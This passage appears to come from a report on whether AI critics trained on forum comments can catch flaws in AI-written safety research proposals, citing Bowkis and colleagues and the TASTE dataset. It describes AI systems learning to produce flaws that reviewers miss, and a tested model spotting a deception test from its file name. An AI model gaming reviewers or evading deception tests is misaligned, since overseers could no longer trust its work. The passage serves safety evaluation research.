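Bowkis and colleagues, however, expect AI errors to differ from human ones. An AI might make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as naming a secret deception test "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested. A critic trained on forum comments might not look for such mistakes.

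They also expect AI-written research to contain the errors that reviewers are worst at finding, because developers train models to produce work that reviewers approve. Suppose 90 of 100 flawed proposals have a familiar kind of flaw, which a critic catches 90% of the time, and 10 have an unfamiliar kind, which it catches 10% of the time. Nine proposals of each kind get past the critic, so unfamiliar flaws rise from a tenth of the flawed proposals to half of those that pass. If the AI that writes the proposals then learns from the ones that passed, the share with unfamiliar flaws could rise further.

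Researchers could use TASTE to start measuring the difference. Its proposals are AI-written, and most of the questions behind them came from human-written proposals. Experts could list the flaws in both sets, and researchers could then test whether a critic trained on human proposals finds fewer of the flaws in the AI-written ones. Even if the critic did equally well on both, the result would be only partly reassuring, because Opus 4.6 had not been trained to get proposals past these reviewers.

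Some errors appear only when several studies are considered together. Bowkis and colleagues warn that ten safety studies can together look like strong evidence even when they all share one doubtful assumption. Each study might be correct within its stated limits, but it would be a mistake to treat the ten as independent. Forum comments usually respond to one post at a time, so a critic trained on them would get little practice at finding such a mistake.
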